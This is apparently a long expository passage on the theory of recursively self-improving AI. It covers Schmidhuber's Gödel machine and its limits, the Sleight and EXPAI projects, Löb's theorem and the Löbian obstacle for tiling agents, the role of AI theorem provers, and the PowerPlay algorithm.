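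But a Gödel machine also starts with a slow searcher, which it must use to find its first proof. A machine that carries out a billion steps per second and searches for its entire 100-year life has about 3 × 10^18 steps in total. If the first useful proof takes a million steps to write, the search is certain to succeed only when the technique that writes it is 40 bits long or shorter. If the technique is 60 bits long, the machine will almost certainly run its initial software until the end of its life.

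Schmidhuber writes that the limits of the initial search "need not be an issue any more" once the machine has made a useful rewrite after some initial part of its lifetime. This assumes that the machine finds the rewrite before its lifetime ends. It also assumes that the first rewrite speeds up the search, but that rewrite might improve only the solver.

### What no search can find

A faster computer helps when a proof takes a lot of computation to find, but not when the usefulness of a rewrite doesn't follow from the axioms. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem imposes this limit, and Schmidhuber accepts that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves a target theorem, however long it runs.

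Another limit is that some problems have no fastest program, as the computer scientist Manuel Blum showed in a theorem published in 1967. These problems have an endless series of faster and faster programs, which also get longer, and no computer can generate the series. A Gödel machine working on such a problem could always improve further, but it could not prove every improvement in the series. Hutter avoids the difficulty by considering only programs that come with a proof of correctness and a time limit. Schmidhuber responds to Blum's theorem as he does to Gödel's and Rice's, by saying that the machine skips what it cannot prove.

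That answer is enough to defend the Global Optimality Theorem, which concerns only the rewrites the machine makes, but it doesn't help anyone predict how much the machine will improve. Schmidhuber points out that people usually don't know in advance whether a given solver has a provable improvement. They find out by doing research, and he argues that a Gödel machine can find out by itself. But it can do so only if a provable improvement exists. If no proof exists, the searcher carries on to the next phase, as it does when a proof exists but would take too long to find in the current phase, so someone watching the machine could not tell the two cases apart.

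Hutter shows that HSEARCH gives correct answers, but the computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to him that the formal system inside HSEARCH cannot prove this. HSEARCH relies on whatever that system proves about other programs, so a proof that HSEARCH is correct would also prove that the system is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem rules this out. HSEARCH could therefore never add a copy of itself to its list of proven programs. A Gödel machine has a similar difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, when it evaluates a rewrite that will also act on proofs.

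### Sleight, a program that can watch itself run

By 2011, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber had built a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, for running a Gödel machine. In his 2013 interview with MIRI, Steunebrink describes Sleight, a platform he built for experiments with code that inspects itself, and for a Gödel machine in particular.

Sleight translates programs from Scheme, a small programming language, and runs them on a virtual machine. A running program can read and change its own source code, variables and list of unfinished procedures. Sleight can run several processes side by side, which suits a design with a solver, a searcher and a scheduler. A process can easily break itself, but it cannot crash the virtual machine.

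Steunebrink wanted a program to be able to choose exactly when to inspect itself. He contrasts this with a machine that works all day and can adjust any of its own settings, but only at 2 am. Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer of the time, this gave a program about 50 million chances per second to start inspecting itself.

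By default, Sleight pauses a process while another inspects it. A programmer can also let the process keep running, so that a program can inspect itself and observe the changes that the inspection causes. Steunebrink compares this to looking at a live scan of your own brain and being able to alter any connection.

Sleight's design also had to address an old problem with self-inspecting languages. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. A program that changes how its own interpreter works needs access to the interpreter's internal state, but the interpreter is also a program, run by another interpreter. Programmers call this stack of interpreters a reflective tower, and in theory it has no top. Steunebrink objects that the rules of such a machine would be circular or have no foundation. That would be a serious defect in a Gödel machine, because its axioms have to describe how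 the machine works.

Sleight uses a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. Where a program in an infinite tower of interpreters would move up a floor to inspect the interpreter above, Sleight takes a state off the stack and continues from there. Where the program would start a new floor below, Sleight saves the current state on the stack. Steunebrink calls the result a "reflective bungalow" and credits the stack to earlier languages.

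In 2013, the project had a machine that could inspect and change itself, but not one that could prove which changes to make. Steunebrink thought the problem of how a machine could inspect itself at any time was solved. He was now trying to write down the rules of Sleight's operation inside a program running on Sleight, which would give a Gödel machine its hardware axioms. He thought the rules were extremely simple, but that Löb's theorem, the source of the Löbian obstacle, might still cause trouble. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that had limited resources and contained the theorem prover itself.

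### From proof to experience

Even then, Steunebrink was not optimistic that someone could program an "ultimate algorithm", switch it on and wait for the results. He expected people would have to raise AI systems more like children, by teaching, testing and correcting them. As a hedge, he was also working with Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University on AERA, a system designed to grow from a small starting program.

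Three years later, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) argued for this second approach in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*. They point out that researchers on self-improvement usually start with an agent and a candidate rewrite and ask whether the agent can prove that the rewrite is good, without asking where the candidate comes from or how to build a system that could judge it. They also doubt that proof makes such a machine safe, because the machine might optimise itself perfectly for a utility function that its designers had got wrong. Schmidhuber, who co-wrote this criticism, also invented the Gödel machine.

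Steunebrink had another reason to turn away from proof. *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?* (Davey, 2016) quotes him as saying, "We cannot accurately describe the environment in all its complexity". Designers also cannot foresee every environment an agent will encounter. A proof from the agent's axioms offers no assurance about what it will do in an environment those axioms don't cover.

The alternative is experience-based AI, or EXPAI, in which a system changes itself without first reasoning about whether the change is good. According to Steunebrink (2017), these changes should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. For instance, a household robot might add a rule that a certain door sticks and needs a harder push. The rule gradually gains influence if pushing harder keeps working; otherwise, the robot drops it and returns to its previous state. The Future of Life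 Institute, which funds research on AI safety, recommended a grant of $196,650 for EXPAI, according to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*.

A Gödel machine has to get a rewrite right before making it, since the rewrite may destroy the old software. An EXPAI system can tolerate mistakes in small changes, so it needs no proof. It also has built-in drives that it cannot delete, while a Gödel machine has no permanently protected software. EXPAI requires a lot of human work, because people have to teach the system and test what it has understood. The method is also weak against changes that do well for a long time and then fail badly, especially if they damage the outside world, because the system can't undo that damage.

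In some ways this was a return to Schmidhuber's work of the 1990s. His success-story algorithm let a learner modify itself, checked from time to time whether reward was coming in faster, and undid the modifications that had not sped it up. Schmidhuber reports that such learners solved a complex task in an unusually large environment. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the older method only measured whether past changes had been useful and did not necessarily favour the best ones.

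The 2016 paper presents AERA as a proof of concept for EXPAI and predicts that better systems will replace it. Steunebrink continued to work on machines that reason about themselves. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) describe Holon, a system that reasons about a whole from the properties of its parts, and require it to be able to determine whether it can preserve some desired property. This is a much narrower question than whether a rewrite will increase reward over the machine's whole life.

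### Smaller machines

Another way to simplify the subject is to study much simpler agents. In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers replace the general-purpose computer with a Moore machine, a device with a fixed number of internal states that reads one symbol and produces one symbol at every step. The agent and the environment are both Moore machines and move at the same time, so the environment doesn't pause while the agent computes. This lets them distinguish adaptation, which they define as finding a better action for the same situation, from self-improvement, which they define as finding the same action more quickly.

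They define a Gödel agent by how well it does across a set of environments. An agent's loss in an environment is the difference between its score and the best score that any agent in the group gets there. The Gödel agent is the one whose largest loss is smallest. For example, with three agents and two environments:

| Agent | Score in environment 1 | Score in environment 2 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
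| A | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 2 |

The best scores in the two environments are 10 and 9, so C falls 2 short in each. C is the Gödel agent even though it does not have the best score in either.

In a preliminary simulation, Zimmermann and colleagues created 500 random environments with five states each. For each agent size from two to eight states, they drew 100,000 random agents and ran every agent in every environment for 100 steps. The smallest worst-case loss fell as the number of agent states increased, though each extra state tended to help less. The experiment shows that a little more internal complexity allows more flexible behaviour. None of these agents searched for proofs or rewrote its own code, and the researchers left open how their agents relate to Schmidhuber's machine.

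In *Gigamachine*, Özkural (2017) tried to make universal search practical on desktop computers. His system writes programs in Scheme and gives each candidate time in proportion to its probability, much as Schmidhuber's searcher does with proof techniques. After solving a problem, it raises the probabilities of the language constructs that appeared in the solution and lets later programs reuse the solution. These updates worked as he intended on toy problems.

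Özkural also faced practical problems that the theory doesn't cover. Many candidate programs failed because they referred to variables that did not exist, so he changed the generator to track which variables were available. A version of the search that always tried the most probable program next quickly ran out of memory. Gigamachine illustrates how much a search can gain from better probabilities, but it doesn't prove anything about its own code.

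### What AI theorem provers change

One objection was that AI systems could not prove non-trivial theorems without human help at crucial points. Schmidhuber replied in 2006 that more and more important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, depended on automated search. The objection is much weaker today.

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November, after finding it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was in Lean,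 a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Michael Rubinstein also checked a shorter version of 76,000 lines, as he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Even if each line required only one choice between two options, a search through all proofs in order of length would have involved 2^76,000 candidates, a number with almost 23,000 digits.

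AI systems avoid this by learning from existing mathematics which steps are promising. In a Gödel machine, a trained model could replace the starting probabilities P(w). If universal search gives the right technique a chance of 1 in 2^60 and a trained model gives it a chance of 1 in 1,000, the hidden constant falls from about 10^18 to 1,000. The design allows this because the Global Optimality Theorem applies to any initial searcher. The model would not have to be reliable, since the machine's special instructions would reject any invalid steps it proposed.

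But the model would then be part of the machine that the proofs are about. The target theorem compares switching now with letting the current searcher continue, so a proof may have to cover what a huge neural network would discover later. Even if the axioms describe every multiplication inside the network exactly, there may be no practical way to work out which theorems it will prove next week. Some proofs can avoid this question, for instance when no later discovery could earn more reward. Otherwise, a better theorem prover finds proofs with less computation but also makes the machine harder to prove things about.

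The environment is a harder problem because a target theorem is usually about the machine's future in the world. Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, are exact statements about numbers, and mathematicians have long agreed on suitable axioms for them. For example, a rewrite might let a program answer customers' questions faster. This would normally earn an extra 100 units of reward, but it might overload another system and lose 1,000 units.

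If the axioms state only that both outcomes are possible, the machine cannot prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. If they assign the overload a probability of 1%, the expected gain is 99 − 10 = 89 units, and the rewrite looks worthwhile. At 10%, the expected gain is 90 − 100 = −10 units, and the machine should keep its current code. The machine can revise this probability as it gathers evidence, but the designer chooses the initial value, and a better theorem prover would not help determine whether that value is right.

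*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) reaches a related result in a simpler setting. A learner asks a teacher about examples of an unknown yes-or-no rule, and wants to know when it can safely do without the teacher. Suppose the learner knows that the rule looks at certain of a number's last three binary digits and checks whether an odd number of them are 1. Asking about 1, 2 and 4 then settles the rule for every number, but asking about 3, 5 and 6 does not, because two different rules can give the same three answers.

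The learner can be certain only because it starts with a specification of which digits matter. Lu proves that a finite routine can use a correct specification, but that no general procedure can extract one from arbitrary program code. Such a procedure would have to solve the halting problem, that is, determine whether any given program ever stops. People can still write specifications for particular programs and prove them correct, but a machine cannot always derive one for the code it contains.

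Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers use AI to write more than 80% of the code for their AI systems, but have to check it line by line because it too often contains things that don't work. One interviewee argues that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". A proof would replace some of that checking, but only where someone has stated exactly what the code should do.

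Proofs that take little computation to find therefore help most with rewrites that make a routine faster without changing its answers. The old routine serves as the specification, and the machine must prove that the new one gives the same outputs in fewer steps, as HSEARCH does. A Gödel machine would also have to show that the time saved outweighs any loss from switching and that the change doesn't harm its later search. For a small subroutine that can be fairly easy, and it requires few assumptions about the world. A rewrite that changes the solver's behaviour needs environment axioms strong enough to show that the new behaviour is better, and nobody knows how to write them for most real environments.

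## Whether a proof-based machine can trust its rewritten self

When a Gödel machine rewrites itself, the new software may also act on proofs. In most cases where the machine would need a reason to trust that software, Löb's theorem (1955) rules out the obvious one, that the software will make only changes it has proved useful.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb asked when a formal system can prove that its own proofs are reliable. Let □P mean "the system has a proof of P". Anyone who relies on the system accepts □P → P for every statement P, that is, if P has a proof, then P is true. Löb's theorem is that the system itself can prove this only for statements it can prove anyway:

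If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

Here T is any formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic. If T could prove □P → P for every P, it could also prove every P, including 0 = 1. A system that proves all its own proofs reliable is therefore inconsistent. Gödel's second theorem is the special case where P is 0 = 1, because □P → P then means that T has no proof of 0 = 1 and so is consistent.

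*Open technical problem*, a post that asks for a more intuitive proof of the theorem, compares it to a self-fulfilling prophecy. If people believe that believing a prophecy would make it come true, they will believe the prophecy.

The usual proof relies on a statement that refers to itself. Let L be the statement "if L has a proof, then P is true", and suppose that T proves □P → P.

1. If L has a proof, then T can also prove that L has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. From L and "L has a proof", T can derive P. So if L has a proof, P has one too.
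2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so T proves □L → □P.
3. Since T also proves □P → P, it proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is just L written in symbols, so T has now proved L.
5. T can therefore prove □L, and with step 3 it proves P.

### From the theorem to the obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI applied the theorem to self-modifying AI in a 2013 draft. Yudkowsky announced the draft in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the most straightforward design doesn't tile, and called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

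Fallenstein and Soares work through the obstacle using a simple agent that has a default action and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggested action only if it comes with a proof, in a system T, that the action is at least as good as the default. A person can easily see that this agent never does worse than its default, as long as what T proves is true.

Suppose the component suggests installing a new version of the agent that works in the same way and also uses T. The agent would have to repeat the person's argument:

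1. The new version will take either its default action or an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. Whatever the new version proves is true.
3. The new version will therefore do at least as well as its default.

The agent can prove step 1 by examining the new version's code. Step 2 is □P → P, where P is any statement that a particular action is at least as good as the default. By Löb's theorem, T can prove step 2 for all these statements only if it already proves the statements themselves. The default would then be no better than any other possible action.

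A person can accept step 2 because they believe T is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. T cannot prove this about itself. The agent may therefore have to reject a new version of itself whose only change is a small and obviously harmless improvement.

Adding step 2 to T as an axiom makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the practical danger with what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent's only goal is that someone presses a button at some point, no matter when. At each time step, the agent can press the button or leave everything unchanged until the next step. If it trusts its own later reasoning, it can argue that at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed later, so waiting is fine. The same argument works at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

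With standard axioms, such as those of ZFC set theory, the agent cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button immediately. A solution to the Löbian obstacle has to allow good rewrites without allowing endless delay.

### Successors with weaker systems

A formal system can prove a weaker one reliable, which partly solves the problem. Let T0 be ZFC. Let T1 be T0 with the added axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 be T1 with the same kind of axiom about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5.

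After seven rewrites, the agent uses T0 and cannot approve another by this argument. If each rewrite doubled its speed, it would stop improving at 128 times its original speed. Each successor can also prove less than its parent, even if it runs faster. Starting with T1,000 would only delay the last rewrite. So would starting with a system that trusts all the numbered systems, because its successor would have to use one of them, and each later rewrite would use a lower-numbered one.

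### Consistent axioms and true ones

In the Global Optimality Theorem, Schmidhuber assumes only that the machine's axioms are consistent, but his proof generally needs them to be sound as well.

A system can be consistent without being sound. One example is ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom that ordinary arithmetic contains a proof of 0 = 1. This system is consistent because, if the axiom led to a contradiction, ordinary arithmetic could prove the axiom false and thereby prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

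Suppose a machine with these axioms and an unlimited lifetime could rewrite itself to search for a proof of 0 = 1 and, once it finds one, pull a lever worth a million points. The machine could prove that this plan will eventually succeed. It might then mistakenly give up steady small rewards and search forever.

In some simpler cases, consistent axioms are enough to rule out a false target theorem. Suppose the machine has a limited lifetime, and its axioms give a finite list of possible futures with an exact probability for each. Comparing the two utilities is then a finite calculation. If the machine had proved a false target theorem, this calculation would prove the opposite from the same axioms, so the axioms would be inconsistent.

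But to use this reasoning to approve a successor, a machine would have to prove its own axioms consistent, which it cannot do.

### A slightly different proof searcher

Fallenstein and Soares conclude that Gödel machines face the Löbian obstacle. They describe a Gödel machine as an agent that by default remains a Gödel machine. When it evaluates a switch to another Gödel machine with the same axioms, it cannot prove that the other machine's proofs are reliable.

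A comment on the lecture notes *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* quotes a MIRI paper on what seems to be the easiest case. A Gödel machine compares two successors that are identical except that one has a very slightly modified proof searcher. To prefer the modified successor, the machine must prove that it will do at least as well as the other. The natural argument is that the modified searcher will also allow only rewrites it has proved useful, but this works only if the machine can show that what the modified searcher proves is true.

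Fallenstein and Soares describe a further problem with the option of keeping the current software. If the axioms were inconsistent, the current software could prove any rewrite useful, and by luck it might install the best possible software. The machine cannot rule this out because it cannot prove its axioms consistent, so it struggles to prove that switching now is strictly better than continuing with its current software. A proof has to cover this possibility even though it is far-fetched.

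### Schmidhuber's reply

Schmidhuber dismisses the worry that later self-changes might be destructive, writing "This is fully taken care of", because the target theorem already covers their effects. He is right if the machine has proved that theorem from sound axioms. But Löb's theorem makes it doubtful that the machine could find such a proof when it cannot foresee what its successor will do.

A machine with a limited lifetime could, in principle, simulate its successor in every possible situation. It would then not have to trust the successor's proofs, because the simulation would include every one of them. But the simulation would take at least as long as running the successor, and a machine with enough time for this would have little use for a better searcher.

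The machine doesn't need foresight if the new software won't act on proofs, for example because it only presses a lever that earns the maximum reward. It also doesn't need foresight if the early gains outweigh anything that could happen later. Suppose that 1,000 steps remain, that the machine can earn between 0 and 1 point per step, and that neither version could make another rewrite for the first 900 steps. During those 900 steps, the new version would earn 0.9 points per step and the old one 0.1. The new version would earn at least 810 points, even if a later rewrite left it earning nothing. The old version could earn at most 90 + 100 = 190. The machine can therefore prove that switching is better without knowing anything about the later rewrites.

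### When trust cancels out

The target theorem compares two futures, so the machine doesn't need to trust later rewrites that would be the same in both. In the earlier example with two speed-ups, the machine would earn 198,000 points in the next 100 million steps if it switched and 100,000 if it waited. Suppose the same later rewrite would follow in either case and add X points. The totals would then be 198,000 + X for switching and 100,000 + X for waiting, so switching is better however badly the later rewrite performs.

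For this to work, the machine has to prove that its searcher would make the same discoveries at the same steps whether or not the machine switches. This is demanding because later proofs are partly about the software that the first rewrite changes.

The condition also causes trouble for a rewrite that Schmidhuber thought might be an easy example, doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. A faster searcher would find the same rewrites sooner, but that helps only if the rewrites are good, which the machine cannot prove in general. It could avoid the question by running the searcher at its old pace and giving the saved time to the solver. Later rewrites would then come at the same steps with or without the speedup, so they would cancel out when the machine compared the two options. But the search would never get faster, and Schmidhuber let the machine rewrite its searcher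 largely to speed up the search.

*AI reflection problem*, an online discussion of the same difficulty, revisits an older suggestion by Wei Dai. The machine could prove that the new system has exactly the same theorems as the old one, instead of proving that the new system's theorems are true. This could suit a rewrite that stores proofs in less memory, for instance. The machine would have no more reason to distrust the new system than the old one, but it could not move to a system that proves more theorems.

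One participant grants that the Gödel machine avoids some Löbian difficulties by comparing the new design directly with the old, but points out a strange asymmetry. The machine might turn itself into a certain agent but not create the same agent by another route, even if it could. If it could build a copy of itself on a second computer, for example, it would first have to prove that the copy's later rewrites would be good in themselves. They wouldn't cancel out against a matching set of rewrites, because without the copy the second computer would do nothing.

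### Proposed ways around the obstacle

The simplest proposal is a fixed checker. A participant in *AI reflection problem* describes a permanent program that searches for proofs and replaces a separate program, which acts in the world, whenever it proves that another would do better. The permanent program never has to approve a change to itself. It would also never get faster, but the participant argues that this matters little, because a fully self-modifying machine might take a century to find its first rewrite, and the fixed checker could find a program that improves itself in the same time.

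But if that program also acts on proofs, approving it requires a reason to trust those proofs. The participant also concedes that the program might accidentally destroy the checker's hardware. A fixed checker works best when people have their own reasons to trust it and when it approves only programs that don't search for proofs themselves.

Another suggestion is that an agent using proof system T could act on proofs of the form "if T is consistent, this action is good". One objection in the same discussion is that such an agent could approve a successor with the same theorem prover, but not one with the same rule for action. The rule amounts to adding the axiom "T is consistent" to T and acting on what the stronger system proves. The successor has to do without that axiom, so it again uses a weaker system than the original agent.

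Some researchers have instead looked for weaker forms of trust that can last through any number of rewrites. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an endless series of systems in which each trusts the next on a condition that holds at every stage, though no system in the series can prove that it always holds. In one version, the condition at stage n is that the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. This series avoids the obstacle, but its systems are unsound. They are consistent, yet they prove that standard set theory is inconsistent, which almost every mathematician believes to be false.

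Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of sound systems. Each trusts the next only for statements that some property holds at every step, where a computer can check any single step. If a computer can simulate the environment, "The AI has not destroyed the world by step n", for every n, is such a statement. The procrastination paradox doesn't arise in the same way, because "Someone will eventually press the button" doesn't have this form. Fallenstein and Soares adapted the method to agents that maximise total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Such an agent can justify any number of rewrites, but Fallenstein and Soares call the method a partial solution, and it doesn't carry over directly to the Gödel machine.

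An agent could instead use probabilities to judge a successor without a proof. Suppose the successor would gain 100 points if its axioms are consistent and lose 10,000 if they aren't. An agent that is 99.9% sure they are consistent would expect the successor to gain 99.9 − 10 = 89.9 points, and could approve it.

A Gödel machine can't reason like this. As a participant in *AI reflection problem* points out, it gives probabilities to states of the environment but not to mathematical statements. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic predictions avoid some consistency problems, because a prediction with a probability below 1 doesn't contradict the outcome even when it turns out wrong. But the machine would still derive those predictions in a formal system that it cannot prove reliable.

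Probabilities also don't remove every problem of self-reference. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to get around the obstacle with probabilities has the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

### Recent work on tiling

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, look for tiling results in agents that maximise expected utility. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

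In one version, the agent chooses all its future responses in a single calculation. It is easy to prove that such an agent never gains by modifying itself, provided its rewards depend only on its behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a later decision. They want results for an agent that cannot predict what its later self will do and must rely on knowing how that self makes decisions.

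An agent that makes one choice at a time comes closer, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns an 80% chance to its other choice being red, its expected winnings are $4 for red and $2 for green, so it presses red. It would do better to rewrite itself to always press green. Demski and colleagues have to rule out such situations to prove that the agent won't choose to modify itself.

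Their most realistic theorem does not require the agent to know its future actions, but it has other strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and cannot lead to further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its best future action as accurately as if it already knew which action that was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

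The theorem also addresses a different problem from the Gödel machine's, since it gives conditions under which an agent has no reason to change itself, whereas a Gödel machine needs to recognise changes that would help. The agent's rewards depend on its actions, not on how it computes them, so a rewrite that made it think faster would be worth nothing unless it also changed those actions.

Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and hope to extend them with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Its early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, which is awkward for agents that rely on their starting beliefs. The theorem they hope to prove is still a conjecture. *Seeking Collaborators*, which describes a project on tiling agents, says its author had no funding for the work.

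In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues connected the Gödel machine to the idea of self-improving language models. They use Kleene's recursion theorem to construct a program that can simulate its own code and choose changes to it. They report a proof that this program is equivalent to a Gödel machine in the rewrites it makes, so the Global Optimality Theorem applies to it too.

The equivalence applies to an abstract program, not to any existing language model. If the theorem's guarantee applies to that program, so do the theorem's assumptions. The program would need sound axioms to be sure that its rewrites were good, and if its successor also acted on proofs, the program would face the same Löbian obstacle as a Gödel machine.

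## How PowerPlay invents a problem and learns to solve it

PowerPlay avoids the Löbian obstacle because its acceptance test covers only a finite list of tasks, each with a time limit. In a simulation that always runs the same way, the system can run a changed solver on every task in the list to find out whether it passes. Unlike a Gödel machine, it never has to reason about everything the new solver might do in the future. But a solver that passes may still fail at tasks that aren't on the list.

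### The basic loop

Schmidhuber calls the basic algorithm Variant I. The system starts with an initial solver and an empty repertoire. It then generates candidate programs and gives each one a limited time to do three jobs:

1. Task invention: write down a new task.
2. Solver modification: change a copy of the current solver.
3. Correctness demonstration: show that the current solver cannot do the new task, and that the changed solver can do the new task and every task in the repertoire.

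If a candidate program fails or runs out of time, the system discards its task and changed solver and tries another program. If a program succeeds, the system replaces the current solver with the changed one, adds the task to the repertoire, and starts searching for the next task.

For example, take a robot arm whose repertoire consists of touching a red block and touching a blue block. Four candidate programs might produce these results:

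| New task | Current solver on the new task | Changed solver on the new task | Changed solver on the old tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the green block | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds on both | Accept |
| Touch the green block | Fails | Succeeds | Fails on red | Reject |
| Touch the block beside the blue one | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds on both | Reject |
| Touch a block that is out of reach | Fails | Fails | Succeeds on both | Reject |

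The arm has never practised touching the block beside the blue one, but its method for the blue block happens to work there too. Solvers often generalise like this, so the system has to spend time checking that the current solver can't already do a new task.

Language models that set tasks for themselves need a similar balance. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a model that proposes tasks is pushed towards unsolvable noise if it is rewarded only when the solver fails, and towards trivial tasks if it is rewarded only when the solver succeeds. PowerPlay accepts a task only if the current solver fails at it and the changed solver succeeds, which excludes both unsolvable tasks and those the solver can already do.

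Schmidhuber argues that searching for a task and a solver together can be much quicker than searching for a solver alone, even though there are far more combinations to try. PowerPlay can choose a task with a solution that is easy to find, whereas a system that has to solve one particular hard task may search for a very long time.

### What counts as a task

Formally, a task in Variant I is a list of four items, (I, J, t, n):

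- I is the identifier, a string of bits that the solver reads to find out which task to do.
- J is the success check, a program that determines whether an attempt succeeded.
- t is the time limit, in steps.
- n is the size limit. The solver must be less than n bits long.

During an attempt, the system records the solver's inputs, rewards, internal state and actions at every step. The success check then runs on this record, called the trace. For the robot arm, the check might require that the last input shows the arm at its target and that no reward was negative, meaning the arm didn't bump into anything.

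In image recognition, a task can specify the correct answer instead of a success check. The task's identifier then contains the address of an image and a code for a question about it. In Schmidhuber's example, the solver eventually learns to answer code 1001 with 1 if the image has at least one black pixel, and code 0111 with 1 if the image shows a cow. The codes have no meaning at first and acquire it as the solver learns from the tasks the system invents.

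PowerPlay's set of possible tasks can be very broad, but a computer must be able to check whether each task has been solved. The same requirement affects current work on language models that invent and solve their own tasks. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) surveys this work and finds that most of it concerns subjects with reliable automatic checks, such as mathematics and programming. Creative writing and scientific hypotheses are much harder to check.

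The time and size limits make compression tasks possible. If the arm takes 50 steps to touch the red block, touching it within 40 steps is a new task, because the current solver fails it. The system can also require each improvement to exceed some minimum, so that it doesn't spend time on many tiny ones.

Variant I is very strict because the limits on old tasks still apply. If a compression task has a size limit of 1,000 bits, every later solver must also be shorter than 1,000 bits, however many new skills it has to include.

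### What "simplest" means

PowerPlay searches for what the full title of Schmidhuber's paper calls "the simplest still unsolvable problem". By "simplest" he means the quickest to find, counting the time needed to invent the task, solve it and show that no old skill was lost. A task that looks easy to a person can therefore count as complicated if learning it disturbs many old skills.

Suppose a 10-bit program and a 13-bit program would both pass the acceptance test. Universal search gives them about 1/1,024 and 1/8,192 of the total search time.

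| | 10-bit program | 13-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to invent the task | 100 | 100 |
| Steps to change the solver | 100 | 1,700 |
| Steps to check the new and old tasks | 39,800 | 200 |
| Total steps | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Search time before the program finishes | About 41 million steps | About 16 million steps |

The 13-bit program is longer and makes a more laborious change, but that change affects few old tasks. Its task is therefore simpler in Schmidhuber's sense and enters the repertoire first.

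What counts as simple also depends on what the system has already learned, because candidate programs can read and reuse the stored tasks, solvers and successful programs. A change that would take 40 bits to describe from scratch might take only 12 if a program can call a stored routine.

*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) describes a more recent way to choose tasks of suitable difficulty. A language model proposes play tasks for a robot, and the system selects one that is new but not too hard. It then stores successful behaviours in a library of skills. The system must estimate a task's difficulty before the robot tries it. PowerPlay needs no such estimate, but it may run an enormous number of failed candidates.

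### How to avoid retesting everything

Running a changed solver on every old task is the obvious way to show that it has kept its old skills. With 1,000 old tasks of 100 steps each, this check takes 100,000 steps for every candidate that reaches it. Schmidhuber suggests three ways to reduce the work.

The most general method is proof. The designer supplies axioms about how the solver works, and the candidate program searches for a proof that the changed solver can do all the tasks and the current one cannot. The proof search can be the same as in a Gödel machine, but the theorem is much narrower because it doesn't involve the value of future rewrites. Proof is also optional in PowerPlay, so the program can run the tasks instead if that would be faster.

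Another method is to keep a list of the tasks that use each component of the solver. A component might be one bit of a program or one connection in a neural network. Suppose a candidate changes components 7 and 12. Tasks 3 and 8 use component 7, and tasks 8 and 20 use component 12, so the system has to retest only tasks 3, 8 and 20. The other 997 tasks don't use the changed components, so the solver handles them exactly as before. If the system accepts the change, it updates the lists, since the solver may now use different components for some tasks.

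*Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2012) introduces a type of network for which such lists are easy to keep. Activating a "halt" neuron stops the computation, and most other neurons stay inactive on any one task. The program that runs the network records each connection it uses and ignores the rest. Resetting the network after an attempt therefore takes no longer than the attempt itself, even if the network is huge.

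These lists also influence which tasks PowerPlay invents. A change that affects three old tasks is quicker to check than one that affects 300, so the search tends to find it sooner. Schmidhuber expected this to divide the solver into fairly independent parts without any explicit instruction.

The third method is to freeze old code, so that candidate programs can add to the solver but cannot change what is already there. This alone doesn't guarantee that old skills survive, because the new code might interfere with them. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* avoids this with programs that request another instruction only when they reach the end of their existing code. If a program solved all the old tasks without requesting more code, it will solve them the same way after the system extends it. The system then has to test the extended program only on the new task.

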